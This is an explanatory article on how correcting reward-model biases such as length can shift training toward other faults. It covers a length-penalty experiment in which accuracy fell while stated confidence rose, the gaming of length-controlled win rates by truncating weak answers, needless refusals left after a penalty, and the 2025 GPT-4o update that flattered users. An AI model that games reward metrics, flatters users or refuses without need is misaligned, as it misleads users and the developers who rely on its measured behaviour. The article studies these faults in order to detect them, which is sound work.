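Correcting a reward can change qualities the developer didn't intend to change. A length penalty, for example, may shorten answers as planned but also make them less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study one form of this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In bias substitution, training shifts from exploiting one fault in a reward to exploiting a related one. Detecting this requires measuring the trained model's own answers for qualities the correction didn't target.

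### A length penalty and its side effects

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on requests from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The scores came from Skywork's Llama 8B reward model, minus a charge for length:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

They tried three values of λ (0, 4 and 8) and trained four models with different random seeds at each value. Besides length, they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with no answer choices. The model also gave an estimate of how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be right.

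| | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers that become wrong after the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

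A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The runs with λ at 0 show that the penalty caused the damage, because the same training without it did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy.

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and the model didn't become any less confident as it made more mistakes. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, most of the changes could be due to chance.

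Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty removes hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The second suggestion fits the earlier finding that an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" made reward models less accurate. However, Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether this reward model favoured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

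The covariance rule offers a simpler explanation for the rise in confidence. A penalty on length raises the average of anything that shorter answers have more of, even if it doesn't affect the reward model's score. But the rule covers only the requests used in training, so it can't fully explain worse performance on trivia questions.

This penalty may also have been unnecessary. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and earlier tests found little length bias in this reward model. The results therefore show the harm done by penalising length too much, and correcting a strong bias might do less harm. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

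Lamparth and colleagues cite a related case in which Miao and colleagues added a length penalty to PPO training of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was needless refusals. That evidence consists of examples rather than measurements against an unpenalised model.

### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check how true quality changed and whether any other spurious feature changed, meaning a feature that can affect the reward without making an answer better.

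| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the runs with λ at 8 as harmful substitution, because accuracy fell and confidence rose.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too large or because it removed something useful. To find out which, a developer can apply a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too large, and if none does, the feature being corrected for probably carried real information. In the experiment, half the penalty didn't improve TriviaQA accuracy either.

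The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction, such as whether a length correction was fitted to human judgements or to those of a language model.

### Why answers written before training aren't enough

Most tests of a reward model use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This is true even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The argument has four steps:

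1. Record the original score, corrected score, true quality and features of every answer in the set.
2. Calculate any benchmark result from these records, such as accuracy or the correlation with length.
3. Use the corrected reward to train several different starting policies. The records stay the same, so every benchmark result does too.
4. The outcomes can still differ, because training acts on the answers that each policy writes, and length may be related to quality differently in each policy's answers.

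Suppose the reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. Each feature has a variance of 1, and β is 1. In the bell-curve model used for the proof, removing length changes the average of any other feature by minus its covariance with length. The table changes one sign from the original proof so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment:

| Starting policy | Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
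|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the original proof, the covariance in the second and third rows is positive, so the policy shows less of the other spurious feature. The definition still counts this decrease as substitution, so a developer should record the direction of each change as well as its size.

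The theorem shows that fixed answers can mislead, but they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that trained policies against ten reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results from PPO. Such a benchmark can help in choosing between reward models but can't show what a particular correction did.

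To determine the outcome, the developer samples answers from both trained policies and compares their average quality and the average of each spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, which follows almost directly from the definitions, since changes in these averages define the outcomes.

The developer can make an estimate before training, with less compute, by sampling answers from the starting policy and weighting each one by exp(reward / β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. This approximates the two trained policies, but it becomes unreliable if training would favour answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

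Rankings also don't show changes in scale. Halving every score leaves each ranking intact, but under the KL penalty it has the same effect as doubling β. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore seem to reduce a bias when it has only weakened the training. Comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction shows whether they shrank.

### A re-test of two corrections

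Lamparth and colleagues applied two published length corrections to five reward models. One was the post-hoc calibration from Huang and colleagues, which subtracts a fitted curve from the scores. The other was a probe from Fein and colleagues, which removes an internal signal that separates long answers from short ones. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. The win rates compare these choices with the same reward model's uncorrected choices, so 50% means no difference:

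| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe | GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
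| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

On AlpacaEval, calibration removed almost all of the pooled correlation between length and score, but it made the choices significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. The pooled correlation did not show this. After calibration, when comparing answers to the same question, the four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval but longer ones on GSM8K, so checking only one set of questions would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

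Most of the differences are small, and the comparison may favour the probe, since Lamparth and Fein helped develop it. They also used only the default setting for the calibration, although users can adjust its strength. The re-test measured no other spurious features, a gap that its authors criticise elsewhere. It can show that quality fell in some cases, but not whether the cause was substitution or overcorrection.

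### The survey of 30 works

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 works on correcting rewards or preference training, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, including the two corrections in the re-test. Another twelve reported better policies but did not check a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

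ODIN, FiMi-RM, counterfactual pairs and response-conditioned training are among the twelve. The paper on adaptive correction is among the five because quality fell with the balanced-data method it tested for comparison. Adaptive correction itself improved the policy, but the evidence for it has the same gap as the evidence for the twelve. The reported gains of all these methods still stand, and the survey doesn't show that any of them caused substitution. But none of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence, which is the feature that changed in the penalty experiment.

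For one of the five, the length-regularised version of DPO, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% in one setting for summarising Reddit posts. The method's developers called the difference not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting had only one training run, so neither calculation accounts for variation between runs.

### Deciding in advance what counts as spurious

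The classification depends on a list of spurious features that the developer draws up beforehand. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once all the other listed features are known. Length often doesn't meet this definition, because extra words can add facts. Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who corrects for length has already declared it spurious. That makes the classification usable, but the developer may still be wrong about length, and only the measured change in quality can show that.

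A developer might also reasonably treat a stated probability as part of quality, since it helps the reader if it is well calibrated. The runs with λ at 8 would then count as overcorrection instead of substitution. If the developer also measured quality with MMLU instead of TriviaQA, those runs would count as having no effect. The loss on TriviaQA is the same under all of these labels, so a decision about release should be based on the measurements rather than the label.

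Correlations with length can suggest what to check. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore encourage undue agreement. But a separate yes-or-no verdict from the same models had no reliable relation to length, and in the training experiment the penalty had no clear effect on how often models gave in to objections.

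The definitions also compare only averages, so they would not detect a model that became overconfident on half its answers and too hesitant on the other half. Real measurements never show a change of exactly zero, so by default Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within the margin of error. Testing ten independent features with a 5% error rate for each still gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

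A small test creates the opposite problem, because its margin of error is so wide that a real loss can easily be reported as no change. At λ = 4, TriviaQA accuracy fell by four points, but the intervals include anything from no loss to a loss of about ten points. It is safer to set the largest acceptable loss before testing and release the model only if the data rule out a larger one.

### Length-controlled and style-controlled comparisons

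Many of the win rates in this field are length-controlled, a measure that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers fit a regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = model + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + request

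The model term measures how good the model's answers are compared with the baseline's, apart from length. The request term accounts for how hard each request is for the baseline. The number c measures how much length affects the judge's choices for this model, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length have a smaller effect. The researchers then set the length difference to zero and average the predicted chance of winning over all requests.

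Suppose the model term is −0.3, c is 0.8, the request term is zero, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, so the log-odds are 0.31 and the model wins 58% of the time. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.3 and the model wins 43% of the time.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Its plain win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can omit useful facts.

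Controlling for length doesn't fully remove its effect, however. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only its target length was changed. A model can also exploit the correction by cutting its weak answers to a few characters, so that their poor quality looks like an effect of length. When Dubois and colleagues altered GPT-4's answers this way, the plain win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Limiting how strongly the regression could attribute losses to length reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

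Even with a perfect correction for length, the model term would still combine every other quality. Suppose a new version sounds more confident, which adds 0.4 to the log-odds, but omits important details, which subtracts 0.4. The length-controlled win rate would stay the same and wouldn't show either change. If the judge can't check facts, more errors may not affect the win rate at all.

Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can include other features, such as lists. Style-controlled rankings apply this idea to votes on Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. The regression estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes, and ranks the models as if their answers didn't differ in style. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which this changed the rankings substantially, with length among the strongest influences. But a style-controlled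 ranking still gives each model a single score, and it removes the benefit of a list or heading that helped the reader.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing the trained model's answers won't reveal a change in a quality that the tests don't measure. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

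OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward's influence, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

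OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.8 points lower than a frank one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user feedback. Training on the main reward alone favours the frank answer. Adding user feedback with a weight of 0.5 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points, even though the weight on the main reward hasn't changed.

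Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model trained to earn those ratings would probably do well. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

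### A test sheet

The tests below compare the starting model, a model trained with the original reward and a model trained with the corrected reward. Without the model trained with the original reward, a developer can't tell the effects of the correction from those of training in general. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the comparison with an unrelated starting model.

How much loss is acceptable depends on the model's use, since a drop in accuracy that is tolerable in a writing assistant may be unacceptable in a medical one.

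| Stage | What to measure | On which answers | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Relation between the corrected score and length, and accuracy on right and wrong answers of different lengths | Several answers per question from the starting model, plus controlled rewrites | The correction has created the opposite bias, or correct answers now lose more often |
| Before training | Relation of length to accuracy, detail, coherence, confidence, agreement and refusals | The same answers from the starting model | No stop, but test every related quality again later |
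| Before training | Standard deviation of the scores, with and without the correction | The same answers | The spread has changed a lot; rescale the scores first |
| During training | Accuracy, coherence, length and the other listed qualities | New answers from the current policy to a fixed set of unfamiliar questions | Any quality falls below its limit |
| During training | Preference between the current policy and the starting model, from a judge that didn't supply the reward | The same new answers | The judge begins to prefer the starting model while the reward keeps rising |
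| After training | Accuracy, supported and unsupported claims, completeness and coherence | New answers from all three models, with several training runs each | The data can't rule out a loss larger than the limit |
| After training | Stated confidence compared with accuracy | Questions with known answers, answered in the model's own words | Confidence rises while accuracy stays the same or falls |
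| After training | Giving in to wrong objections, flattery and needless refusals | Conversations in which the user is wrong, and harmless requests that sound risky | Any of these exceeds its limit |
| After training | Fit between length and request | Requests for brief answers, full explanations and exact limits | Answers ignore the request, or become short by omitting needed facts |
| Before release | Impressions of experienced testers | Their own conversations with the model | Several testers report the same problem; hold the release until someone has measured it |
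| Before release | Results of a small user trial, including measures that the reward didn't use | Ordinary conversations | Any of those measures gets worse, even if users' ratings improve |
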